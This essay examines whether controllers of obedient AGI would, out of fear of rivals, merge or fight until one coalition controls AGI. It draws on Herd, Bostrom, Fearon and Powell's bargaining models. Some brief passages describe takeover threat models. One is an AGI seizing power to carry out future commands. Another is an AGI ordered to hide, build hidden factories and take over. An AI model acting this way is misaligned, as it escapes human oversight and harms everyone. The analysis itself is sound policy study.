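# Whether fear of rivals would put AGI under a single controlling coalition

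## What a single controlling coalition would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Much of the writing about its dangers concerns systems that escape human control. A smaller literature considers what the owners of AGIs would do about one another if every AGI obeyed its owners. Each owner would have reason to fear the rest, so control might soon pass to a single group, which could be the United States and China together, an alliance of democracies, or one state alone.

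In one scenario, three governments, in Washington, Beijing and London, each control an AGI, and none can see what the other two ask theirs to do. One may have asked for a cancer drug and another for a way into its neighbours' missile control systems. Each government can sabotage the others' data centres while it still has the means. It can wait, and accept that another may attack first or pull ahead. Or it can join forces with one or both of the others, which means sharing its AGI, the most powerful thing it owns, with people it has good reason to distrust.

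### Obedient AGI and its controllers

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also requires that the system do nearly all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The cost condition makes sense for a question about power, because a system that could do anything, but only at ruinous expense, would not alarm rivals much.

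An instruction-following AGI carries out the orders of particular people and pursues no values of its own. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd compares it to a good employee. If the boss asks for higher sales of one product, the employee does not take customers from another product to get them, since the boss might object. If the boss asks for a European division, the employee brings back plans before spending the budget. In Herd's more exact version, the AGI's only goal is to do what its humans have told it, would tell it now and will tell it later. Because the goal includes later orders, the AGI has a reason to avoid any step that would stop its humans from changing their minds.

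Herd expects developers to prefer this design to an AGI that acts on its own judgment of human values, because nobody has to settle ethics before switching it on and people can stop and correct it as it improves. Herd also describes ways the design could fail. For example, an AGI that took obedience to an extreme might seize power so that it could carry out any future command. If engineers solve all of these problems, the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Herd concedes that obedient AGI makes this danger worse, and would not want to give the orders "because it would paint a target on my back."

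An AGI's controller is whoever gives it orders, which could be a person, a company, a government or a group. The controller can be hard to identify. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that every AGI project has to decide what its system will answer to, and that the obvious choice is to let the project's governing board decide wherever the written rules are unclear or need changing. In a private company, the chief executive may have the real control, since he or she could outwit the board or ignore it. So even when an AGI is described as American, there might be a dispute about which Americans it obeys.

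Proliferation means growth in the number of separate controllers, which has little to do with the number of machines. A government can run a million copies of its AGI without causing proliferation, but a second government that steals one copy becomes a new controller that might use AGI against the others, which is the danger Herd describes.

### Bostrom's singleton

The end point of such a consolidation is usually called a singleton, a name given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

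This definition leaves open how the agency governs. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code, which spreads because its followers favour one another until everyone else benefits from adopting it. A treaty organisation is not among his examples, but it would qualify if it had both powers. Existing ones fall far short. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could not stop North Korea from leaving it in 1994 or from testing a bomb in 2006.

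A singleton also need not be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, where millions of people pursue their own aims under one state. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant can safely leave. The drawback is that everyone depends on a single order. In a divided world, a badly run state loses ground to others, its people emigrate, and its neighbours invade or offer a better model. A bad singleton would face no such outside pressure, and Bostrom adds that with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

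Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and on to international bodies. This trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of independent states also rose while international organisations multiplied. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 193 by 2011. Bostrom also sets no date, so a singleton that took a thousand years to form would fit his hypothesis, whereas a consolidation driven by fear of rival AGIs would have to happen within years.

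A controlling coalition is narrower than a singleton. It is a group that jointly holds the most capable AGI and can stop others from building or using a rival, but it could leave taxes, borders and criminal law to national governments. Bostrom describes a similarly limited power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A world that discovered a civilisation-destroying technology would need some institution able to prevent wars between great powers and to regulate the technology, but that institution would not need to make states cooperate on everything else. A group with the only advanced AGI might not stay within such limits, because it would have the means to take on the rest of a singleton's powers whenever it liked.

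### How one controller could pull ahead

Three governments with equal AGIs would have little hope of dominating one another. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress becomes very fast, could upset that balance. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes early superintelligent machines quickly building more advanced ones, with the acceleration spreading to other technologies. A government that started a few months ahead might then be decades ahead militarily.

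A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A Forethought note suggests, in what it labels as speculation, that the leading project could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and keep competitors from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. How far ahead the leader would get depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how much of it the project can carry out without outside suppliers. Progress might instead hit bottlenecks while competitors catch up. In the companion note on an international project, Forethought's author gives more weight than before to a fairly muted explosion from software improvements alone.

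Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. The United States, China and Britain might each be able to wreck the other two long before any of them could rule the others. During that period, each government would have reason to fear its rivals, and none could safely end the contest.

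A pivotal act is an action that stops anyone else from building a rival AGI. It requires less than world domination, since the actor has to block only one kind of project, but the actor must keep blocking it. For example, a government might break into its rivals' networks, ruin their training runs and then monitor every large stock of AI chips. Herd, who calls this a "critical act", doubts that the people in charge would have the nerve to do it. If AI improves gradually, they would also risk nuclear war, because China could treat sabotage of its AGI project as an act of war. Herd has some hope for a gentler version, in which the few who already control AGIs, advised by those AGIs, agree to stop anyone else from gaining control of one.

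Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it could be better to follow a path of development that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which that actor could use if necessary when a failure of coordination threatens human survival. Whether this path would be better depends heavily on who the actor is.

### Three forms and two routes

The forms differ in who holds control. A condominium is joint control by two rival powers, here the United States and China, as equals. The term comes from international law, where it describes territory under shared sovereignty, such as the New Hebrides in the Pacific, which Britain and France ran jointly until 1980. An allied consortium is joint control by friendly states, most likely led by the United States. A hegemon is one state, or one company or faction within it, that controls AGI alone and can impose its terms on everyone else. It is a coalition only in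 the limited sense that some group of people inside it must keep cooperating.

A single controlling coalition could form through a negotiated merger or through conquest. In a negotiated merger, rivals pool their AGI projects, or control over them, in return for guaranteed shares. Conquest ends a rival's independent control by force, sabotage or coercion. Destroying a rival's data centre and reliably preventing its reconstruction would be enough, even without occupying its capital.

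A condominium has to begin with a merger. For example, Washington and Beijing might place their best systems under a joint command that needed consent from both to issue any major order. War between them could not produce a condominium, because the loser would not be an equal. The two could still use conquest against third parties, for instance by threatening to cut off London's supply of chips unless it handed over its AGI.

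An allied consortium could also start by agreement, as in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", a single project owned by several countries, with the United States holding a slight majority. The draft treaty invites China to join, but only as a minority shareholder, and Beijing might prefer to stay outside with its own AGI. The allies would then become a controlling coalition only once China gave up its independent project, and if China refused, they would have to cripple that project. It would therefore be natural for a consortium to combine a merger among its members with conquest of outsiders, which is more violent than the word "allied" suggests.

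A hegemon could most simply arise by conquest, with one government disabling the other two systems and keeping its own. It could also arise by merger, which is quite easy to imagine within a country. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a corporation that buys up its competitors while the American government waives antitrust enforcement. Bostrom wants investors all over the world to own the shares, and would give foreign governments votes as shareholders. A less open version would leave a handful of Americans in charge of the only leading project. Between states, the equivalent would be a negotiated surrender, with Britain giving up its AGI in exchange for a guaranteed income from the American one.

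The two routes overlap. Forethought notes that countries that had fallen behind could threaten war, or withhold essential components for making chips, until the leader gave them access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). The result might be a signed agreement reached mostly out of fear. In his original note, Bostrom gives one reason the timing matters: a singleton created before anyone had a decisive advantage could share the benefits more equally than one built afterwards by a winner.

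### Joint control and joint rules

Several well-known proposals for international cooperation on AGI would leave each system with its present controller and subject all the controllers to common rules, rather than put any AGI under joint control. The two arrangements differ in who commands the AGI. Under joint control, Washington and Beijing would command one system together, whereas under common rules each would command its own, within limits that the other could check.

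Bostrom illustrates the difference with an imaginary weapon that would let whichever state struck first win safely. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its arsenal and send inspectors to check that none rebuilt it. Alternatively, the authority could keep an arsenal of its own to guard against states that cheat. For AGI, the first option corresponds to joint rules and the second to joint control. In a footnote, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn similarly distinguish centralising control of a dangerous technology from monitoring everyone who has it.

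*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a system of rules, although its deal between the United States and China to manage superintelligence could easily be mistaken for a condominium. As *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training their own models in data centres that both governments can audit, under a ceiling on capabilities that the governments raise together. The governments do share control of the supply of new chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) asks for much less. It recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

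By contrast, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes joint control of AGI. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments founded to own the global satellite communications network, and the paper distinguishes it from a standards agency, or "an IAEA for AI".

Bostrom's investment model fits neither description neatly. He treats ownership and control of the AGI project as one half of governance and the rules that governments impose on the sector as the other. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an overview of the model and its competitors, assigns control of the project under this model to the host government and the heads of the laboratories. The participating governments would control an Intelsat arrangement, and the host government alone would control a national crash programme like the Manhattan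 Project. Foreign shareholders in Bostrom's corporation would therefore own a substantial share of it but have little control over the project.

The difference between a joint project and joint rules matters most when an agreement breaks down. A state that leaves a joint project may lose access to the AGI, unless it has copied the weights or the computers are on its territory, while a state that leaves a set of rules keeps its own AGI and can start removing the limits the same day. Joint rules therefore do not reduce the number of controllers, though they give each controller better information about the others and some warning. How much this helps depends on how long a government would need to turn a system that complies with the rules into one that could win.

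## Why fear of rivals might lead to one coalition

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), a short post by Seth Herd, gives the most direct argument that owners of obedient AGIs would have to combine or fight. Herd spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before moving to AI safety, and admits that getting rivals to coordinate is not really his area. He asks readers to prove the argument wrong. Two days after publishing the post, he revised its conclusion to one that makes consolidation much more likely.

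### Herd's argument

The argument begins with the people who run AGI projects, who tend to like power and who prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. An obedient AGI is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own, so they will have a credible technical excuse for building the kind that keeps them in charge.

They could then use this AGI for a pivotal act, but Herd at first expected that they would not. He reasoned that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will have no exotic way to disable the world's AI chips all at once, and the cruder methods require boldness and risk nuclear war. He is not quite consistent, though, because he ends a section whose heading predicts no pivotal act by calling it naive to expect governments to pass up world-changing power.

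If nobody acts, AGIs will spread, and each will soon be able to improve itself. Sooner or later, someone will order an AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over, and whoever does this first will probably win. The AGI might set up robotic factories that build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary. It could use their output to raise its own intelligence and invent weapons, until it had one that would win with no more violence than its owner would accept. Better network security would not prevent these preparations, because they need not touch anyone else's network.

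Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all of them would rather everyone cooperated than everyone betrayed. Players who meet repeatedly can deter betrayal by threatening to retaliate in a later round, but after a successful takeover there is no later round.

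The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma may be too gloomy. A government that would rather live beside its rivals than fight them has no reason to strike unless it expects one of them to, which makes the situation closer to a stag hunt. Suppose such a government values lasting peace at 1, defeat at 0 and striking first at 0.7, after allowing for the costs and the chance of failure. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of striking, waiting is worth 0.95 when there is one rival. With seven rivals it is worth 0.95^7, or just under 0.7, so even this peaceful government would do better to attack. Seven rivals would also be harder to defeat than one, however, which would lower the 0.7. Fear could therefore start a war even if no government wanted to rule the others. But reassurance could also prevent the war, which it could not do in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

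In Herd's original ending, the result was extinction or a permanent dictatorship, because the most vicious controllers of AGI would strike while better ones still hoped for peace. After discussion with readers, he decided that this danger was too obvious to ignore, and that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before self-improving AGI spread.

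### The hope for a collective act

Herd would like the first few controllers to do this together. Cooperation would be easiest if they were few and had similar values, and he thinks political pressure beforehand could help. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on new AGI projects and promise to share the benefits broadly, hoping that other governments would agree to it, at least formally. Their AGIs would enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Enforcement might require universal surveillance, and Herd does not know whether any form of encryption could make that compatible with privacy.

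The members could keep separate AGIs and still act together towards outsiders, so this is a looser arrangement than joint command. Herd also intends it to be temporary. The controllers would use their obedient AGIs to work out how to build one with good values, then hand control to it before someone worse took charge. He offers no mechanism that would make them do so.

If the controllers do not cooperate this well, Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems under different governments, "but not indefinitely", unless the systems came up with coordination strategies that no human has thought of. None of his readers' suggestions seemed workable to him. He does not say how long "a while" might be, and the case for urgent consolidation depends a lot on whether it is five years or a hundred.

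### From companies to governments

Some consolidation could happen inside each country first. In the short note *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Herd argues that a government can control AGI without building it or nationalising any company. He says it only takes "a couple of guys with guns" to tell the company that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. Politicians may be slow to see the need, but he is confident that national security officials will not be. Forethought similarly considers a private company the least likely kind of AGI developer to become a de facto world government, because its own state can monitor it and take it over by force.

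A reader of Herd's note doubted that governments would take control of AI companies, arguing that technology companies might detect a takeover in advance and punish it, since they carry the government's messages and could show unfavorable search results about a hostile politician. Herd answered that this might be true of Google and Meta but not of OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not control media, and that existing security laws would probably be enough for a takeover. The shift of control from companies to governments is the most plausible step in the consolidation, because a state already has a monopoly on force over the companies in its territory. Nobody has such a monopoly over Washington and Beijing, so the same reasoning cannot show that the two governments would end up in one coalition.

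Herd has become more insistent on limiting how many parties control AGI. In January 2025, on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote that a standoff between an American and a Chinese AGI could be disastrous, or could go well if the United States took the right tone and further proliferation stopped. By May, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he thought AGI would probably favour aggressive first movers. The only realistic check he saw was early government control, and he complained that people rarely consider a US–China agreement to stop AGI from spreading.

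*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) goes furthest. Herd now argues that the fewer individuals who control AGI at the start, the better, and that even a lone ruler might be the least bad practical option. He thinks rulers become cruel because they compete for power, and that one with no rivals left to fear would tend to improve. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under such a ruler at 90–99%, but admits that his guesses are unreliable and that no ruler in history has been that secure. He says a small cooperative group would have most of the same advantages, with less risk that one exceptionally bad person gets all the power. But his estimates are for a ruler who has already won, and by his own account, competing for power would make the contenders worse before then.

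### The arithmetic of many controllers

Suppose that each of *n* controllers independently attempts a takeover with probability *q* in any given year. Each has a 1 − *q* chance of making no attempt that year, so the chance that nobody makes an attempt in *T* years is (1 − *q*)^(*nT*), which falls as *n* grows. The table uses a *q* of 0.5%, chosen only for illustration.

| Controllers | No attempt in 20 years | No attempt in 100 years | Years until an attempt is as likely as not |
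|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 5 | 61% | 8% | 28 |
| 9 | 41% | 1% | 15 |
| 20 | 13% | under 0.01% | 7 |

Herd's "not indefinitely" follows because, if *q* stays at any fixed level above zero, the chance of continued peace falls towards zero over time. With two controllers, an attempt could be further off than most governments plan for, but with twenty, one would probably come within a decade.

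Lowering each controller's chance of making an attempt would also reduce the risk. Twenty controllers who each had a 0.05% chance per year would be as safe as two at 0.5%, so inspections or better internal checks could in principle reduce the risk as much as consolidation. Some controllers are also more dangerous than others. A single reckless one with a 10% chance per year leaves only a 12% chance of twenty years without an attempt, slightly worse than twenty controllers at 0.5%. Keeping out that one controller would reduce the risk more than merging most of the others.

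Independence is a doubtful assumption too. If the same crises tempted every controller at once, the dangerous years would coincide, and each extra controller would add less risk than the table implies. *q* would also change as the number of controllers grew. It might rise because every government would have more rivals to fear, although one reader of Herd's 2024 post suggested that an aggressor would face a larger alliance of everyone else, which might lower *q*. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945. Herd cites these nine states as a reason for some comfort, but worries that there are *only* nine.

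The formula also ignores how a coalition without rivals might treat everyone else, so a single coalition counts as perfectly safe even if it is tyrannical. Suppose instead that any takeover attempt is as bad as tyranny by the coalition. Over twenty years, replacing twenty controllers with one coalition would then reduce the danger unless the coalition had more than an 87% chance of becoming tyrannical. Replacing two controllers with one would reduce it only if that chance was below 18%. Someone who shared Herd's optimism about secure rulers would therefore merge the last two controllers, but someone who put the risk of tyranny at 25% would not. On these numbers, there is a strong case for stopping proliferation but a much weaker one for reducing the number of controllers to one.

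### Whether the first attack would win

One commenter found a contradiction in Herd's post, which says both that a pivotal act would be difficult and that the first to attack would win. To win permanently, an attacker would have to stop anyone from building a rival AGI afterwards, which would be a pivotal act. If pivotal acts are too hard, the attacker cannot keep its victory, and if they are feasible, the first AGI's owners could have performed one.

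Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, and that decent people might put off something so bloody and dangerous until it had become bloodier, or until the worst controller did it. This is a reasonable answer, particularly if AGIs become much more powerful between the first opportunity and the last. But it makes the argument depend less on what AGIs can do and more on what their owners are willing to do. The commenter's point also makes early consolidation more likely, since a government that knows a first strike would work has a strong reason to act before there are twenty rivals.

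Both of them assume that attack beats defence. Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd quotes, states the conditions for this more carefully. Future conflict would have to come to depend on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone would have to be able to develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold because of adverse selection. An attacker can search all possible technologies for one that meets the conditions, whereas a defender has to be ready for every technology an attacker might choose.

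*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes a similar case with examples. Releasing two pandemics at once costs far less than preparing for several. Even if a country spends hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors, an enemy can still send the bomb in a shipping container to a port near the capital. The post predicts that the American and Chinese governments will nationalise the leading laboratories, recognise a shared interest in keeping such weapons from everyone else, and perhaps take over the entire AI supply chain to do so. On this view, threats of retaliation would not be enough because they stop working as the number of actors grows.

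A commenter reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that bioweapons are slow, drone swarms can stop other drone swarms, and no weapon short of a superintelligence in a test tube would let a terrorist cell defeat an army. The commenter accepts that a small group might *harm* the strongest powers but welcomes this, because rulers had to take peasants into account once a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. In the commenter's view, a world where only a few big actors could threaten anyone would look like North Korea.

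How far control consolidates depends heavily on whether AGI weapons can defeat a rival or only harm it. Herd's first strike has to defeat the other controllers before they can respond. If AGI produces weapons that can only do terrible harm, two governments that each have them can deter one another for a long time, as nuclear powers have. The same weapons would be much more dangerous if a hundred actors had them and some were suicidal. Such weapons therefore give the existing controllers a motive to suppress newcomers together, but little motive to give up their own AGIs.

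Another reader thought the AGIs themselves would prevent the worst. Every controller would have superhuman advice, and a well-designed system would warn its owner if an order was going to end in disaster. If it was obvious that a winner-take-all contest would ruin everyone and that a cooperative alternative existed, all the advisers would say so.

That would help prevent wars that start from miscalculation, but it would help less if the two sides' interests really conflicted. An honest adviser might tell Beijing that its chance of winning a war was 60% this year and would be 20% next year, and that Washington could not be held next year to anything it promised now. In the bargaining theory of war, this is a standard cause of fighting. Obedient AGIs might still make peace more likely by finding ways to make promises verifiable, as Herd hopes. But an adviser built to serve one government would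 not necessarily recommend what was best for all of them.

### Balancing against the leader

Even if Herd is right about the danger, states may respond by dividing into blocs. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance (join the weaker side against the strongest power) rather than bandwagon (join the strongest). He contrasted states with politicians who lose a party's nomination, who can safely rally behind the winner because losing does not endanger them. A state that helps the strongest power win may then be at its mercy.

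In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt amended this theory after studying alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He found that states balanced against threats more than against power alone, and that threat also depended on how close a state was, how well it could attack and how aggressive it seemed. Balancing was much more common than bandwagoning. The states that bandwagoned were mostly weak, with a threatening neighbour and no useful allies.

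This suggests that if the United States had a modest lead in AGI, China might seek partners among other countries that feared American control by offering them chips or models. Britain would probably still side with the United States, because the two have been allies for generations and Britain does not expect an American attack. The result would be two blocs. A single coalition would form only once the leader was so far ahead that balancing against it was hopeless. An intelligence explosion might create such a lead before an opposing alliance had time to form.

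Balancing has also failed in the past. Alliances against the Chinese state of Qin repeatedly fell apart. Its six remaining rivals all had an interest in stopping it, but each preferred that the others do the fighting, and Qin conquered them one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

The same temptation would weaken a coalition against newcomers. If Washington sabotaged a new AGI project in a third country, Beijing would be protected too, without spending anything or risking retaliation. With only two controllers, each might gain enough from suppressing newcomers to act alone if necessary, but with ten, most would wait for someone else to act. They might also disagree about which newcomers were dangerous, since an AGI in London would worry Beijing more than Washington. Cooperation against proliferation would therefore be easiest while there were still few controllers, which is also when the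 danger would be least visible.

### A standoff that lasts

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect a standoff in which several states keep their own AI projects and none dares to seek dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if milder measures failed. The threat is credible because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. To make the standoff more stable, they want states to agree on what would trigger an attack and to build data centres away from cities. Several controllers could then coexist as long as each could monitor and sabotage the others' projects. The standoff could most obviously fail through hidden factories like Herd's. It could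 also fail if progress came mostly from better algorithms, because spies would have no new buildings to detect. The standoff is probably most stable in the years just before AGI, and a government that expected it to break down would have reason to negotiate a merger, or prepare an attack, while it still held.

### Models that anyone can download

A standoff and a coalition both require that few enough actors control AGI for them to be watched. Open-weight models make it harder to keep that number small, because their developers publish the trained system for anyone to download. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish some of the best open-weight models, and American companies have adopted them because they are cheap and easy to customise.

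These models are not AGIs, and the best of them are some months behind the leading closed systems. But if developers kept releasing models with the same lag after AGI arrived, every company and government with enough chips could control an AGI within a year, and nobody could recall the copies. The American government could respond by keeping Chinese models out of sensitive work and encouraging American open models as an alternative. That might reduce American dependence on China, but it would make even more capable models publicly available. The leading governments are now competing to supply the rest of the world with AI, which is nearly the opposite of what Herd's coalition would require.

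A coalition could still try to control the hardware. Someone with a downloaded AGI and a few hundred chips would be a much weaker rival than a government with millions, and might take years to do what the government could do in weeks. But controlling hardware gives less protection as algorithms improve, because a dangerous AGI then needs less computing power. A coalition that formed late would have to police ordinary computers as well as large data centres, which would require far more intrusive surveillance than a chip treaty would. So if the great powers want to keep AGI to themselves, they have a strong reason to agree before anyone publishes one.

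## Negotiated merger or conquest

Even the winner of a war loses something by fighting it. If Washington and Beijing could both foresee how a war over AGI would end, they should prefer to agree to that result by treaty and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon modeled why governments fight anyway. His model helps show when rivals would merge their AGI projects and when they would try to destroy each other's.

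### Why a deal should beat a war

Suppose A and B both want something worth 1 in total, such as control of AGI. In a war, A would win all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B would. Whoever won, the fighting would cause losses of *a* for A and *b* for B. On average, A would get *p* − *a* from war and B would get 1 − *p* − *b*. A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Both prefer any split between those limits to war. Such splits always exist because the limits are *a* + *b* apart, which is the combined loss from fighting.

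Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The terms of a deal would depend on each side's chance of winning a war. If the United States had an 80% chance and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, both would prefer a deal to war if it gave the United States between 70% and 90%. China would be a junior partner. An equal split would satisfy both governments only if neither had more than a 60% chance of winning. But if each side would lose the equivalent of 40% of the prize, an equal split could satisfy even a government with an almost 90% chance. Equal shared control therefore requires either that the two sides be nearly equal in strength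 or that war be so destructive that being stronger is not worth much.

Fearon measures the losses from war against the value of winning, so the same casualties count for less when winning is worth more. A government that expects AGI to decide everything therefore accepts a narrower range of deals than one that sees AGI as a useful industry.

### Why they might fight anyway

Fearon considers three reasons why rational governments might miss such a deal: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

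Private information matters because each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and gains by exaggerating. If both people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split could satisfy them both. AGI makes this worse because, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out, satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are but not which algorithms run inside them. The essay gives the example of the Soviet Union, which supposedly flew the same fighter planes over its parades several times to make its air force look bigger. Proving that a new cyberweapon works is harder still, because a demonstration would show the enemy which flaw to repair.

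A government that is far ahead may prefer to look weaker than it is, so that nobody attacks while an attack could still work. This makes merger talks awkward to open. To explain why its rival should accept a 40% share, the leader has to reveal its lead, which also gives the rival its best reason to attack at once.

More openness might therefore not bring peace. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that explanations of war based on private information give an odd account of 1939. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him. Similarly, inspections meant to prevent a war could start one if they proved to Beijing that the American lead was about to become permanent.

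When a stake looks indivisible, the real obstacle to a bargain is that one side will later be able to break it, which is called a commitment problem. Control of an AGI might look indivisible because the AGI can obey only one of two commanders who give opposite orders. But Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because governments can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Powell adds that if two states would each win a war half the time, a coin toss would give them the same chances without the destruction. States do not toss coins for territory because the loser could refuse to hand it over, and the loser of a coin toss for AGI would have even more reason to refuse.

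### How a shift in power causes war

Powell shows that a commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other. A state that is weak now but rising would like to promise its stronger rival a share of future benefits in exchange for peace. But once it has risen, it will want to break that promise. The rival foresees this and, if the shift in power is both large and fast, attacks while it can still win.

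In a hypothetical example, two governments, a leader and a laggard, have to divide benefits worth 1 now and 9 later, after AGI has transformed the economy. The laggard has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance later, when the leader's AGI has improved. The winner takes all the benefits from then on. War would reduce each side's benefits by 1 if fought now and by 0.9 if fought later.

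If the laggard attacks now, it has an even chance of winning 10 and loses 1 by fighting, so attacking is worth 4. If it waits, the leader can give it all of the present value, which is 1. The leader would also like to promise it a generous share of the future, but the laggard can't rely on that promise, because a later war would be worth nothing to it (a 10% chance of winning 9, minus 0.9 for fighting). The leader could then offer it nothing and still expect it to give in. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the laggard attacks.

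This assumes that the leader dictates the later terms. The laggard might instead win every concession the leader would make to avoid a war. The leader would expect 7.2 from a later war, so it would concede up to 1.8. Waiting would then be worth 2.8 to the laggard, which is still less than 4.

| Outcome | Laggard gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 4 | 4 |
| Peace, with the leader dictating later terms | 1 | 9 |
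| Peace, with the laggard bargaining as well as possible | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Joint project, laggard's share binding at 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Joint project, laggard's share binding at 60% | 6 | 4 |

A binding share of 40% to 60% in a joint project would leave neither government worse off than war would, and any share strictly between those figures would leave both better off. The leader should be willing to sign, since the alternative is an attack that leaves it with a payoff of 4. The agreement therefore depends on whether the two governments can make the share binding.

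Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the shift in power between periods exceeds the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, the total is 10 and each side could get 4 by fighting, so the surplus is 2. What the leader could get by fighting rises from 4 to 7.2, and this shift of 3.2 exceeds the surplus, so the condition holds.

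If states care about the future almost as much as the present, and war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). In the example, war destroys a fifth of the total, so the limit is 25 percentage points. The laggard's chance falls by 40 points, so it attacks. If war would destroy half of everything, the limit is 100 points, and no shift in power is large enough. This gives good reason to think that nuclear weapons would prevent a war over AGI, as long as both sides keep arsenals that can survive an attack. A technology for finding missile submarines could therefore make war more likely, even if nobody intended to use it.

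Powell finds that the same limit applies to first-strike advantages. A government that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which is also a sudden shift in power. With a fifth of the prize at risk, two patient states can still settle unless a surprise attack gives the attacker a chance of winning more than 25 percentage points higher than it would have if attacked.

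The example probably overstates how decisive a war would be. A laggard that bombed the leader's data centres would delay the leader by perhaps a year or two, but it would not gain an AGI, and both governments would then be in the same position as before. This makes an attack less attractive, although sabotage takes far fewer resources than a war and a desperate laggard could repeat it.

The model also implies that the laggard is more likely to attack than the leader, during the period when it can still do something about its decline. Once a government has a powerful AGI, its rivals have nothing to gain from fighting, so it can dictate terms without conquering them. On this account, a hegemon would be more likely to emerge from a surrender, or from a preventive war that the laggard started and lost, than from an unprovoked attack by the leader.

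### What could make a share binding

Companies can merge on the promise of shares because courts enforce such promises, but no court could enforce a similar deal between the United States and China. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, fall behind a third, OpenBrain, and merge to catch up. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the merged company, its chief executive becomes president, and both sides agree to continue with Elaris's model.

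*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other states usually punish a treaty-breaker by withdrawing trade and military cooperation, but a country with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

The simplest solution is to stop the shift in power. If the laggard in the worked example kept at least a 43% chance of winning a later war, it would have no reason to attack now, even if the leader dictated all the later terms. If the laggard bargained as well as possible, a 23% chance would be enough. A joint project might preserve such a chance by putting half the computers on the laggard's territory and the laggard's own engineers in the control rooms, perhaps with divided model weights or kill switches. The laggard would then rely more on what it could do if the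 leader cheated than on the percentage in the treaty. A joint slowdown like Plan A would instead make the shift more gradual.

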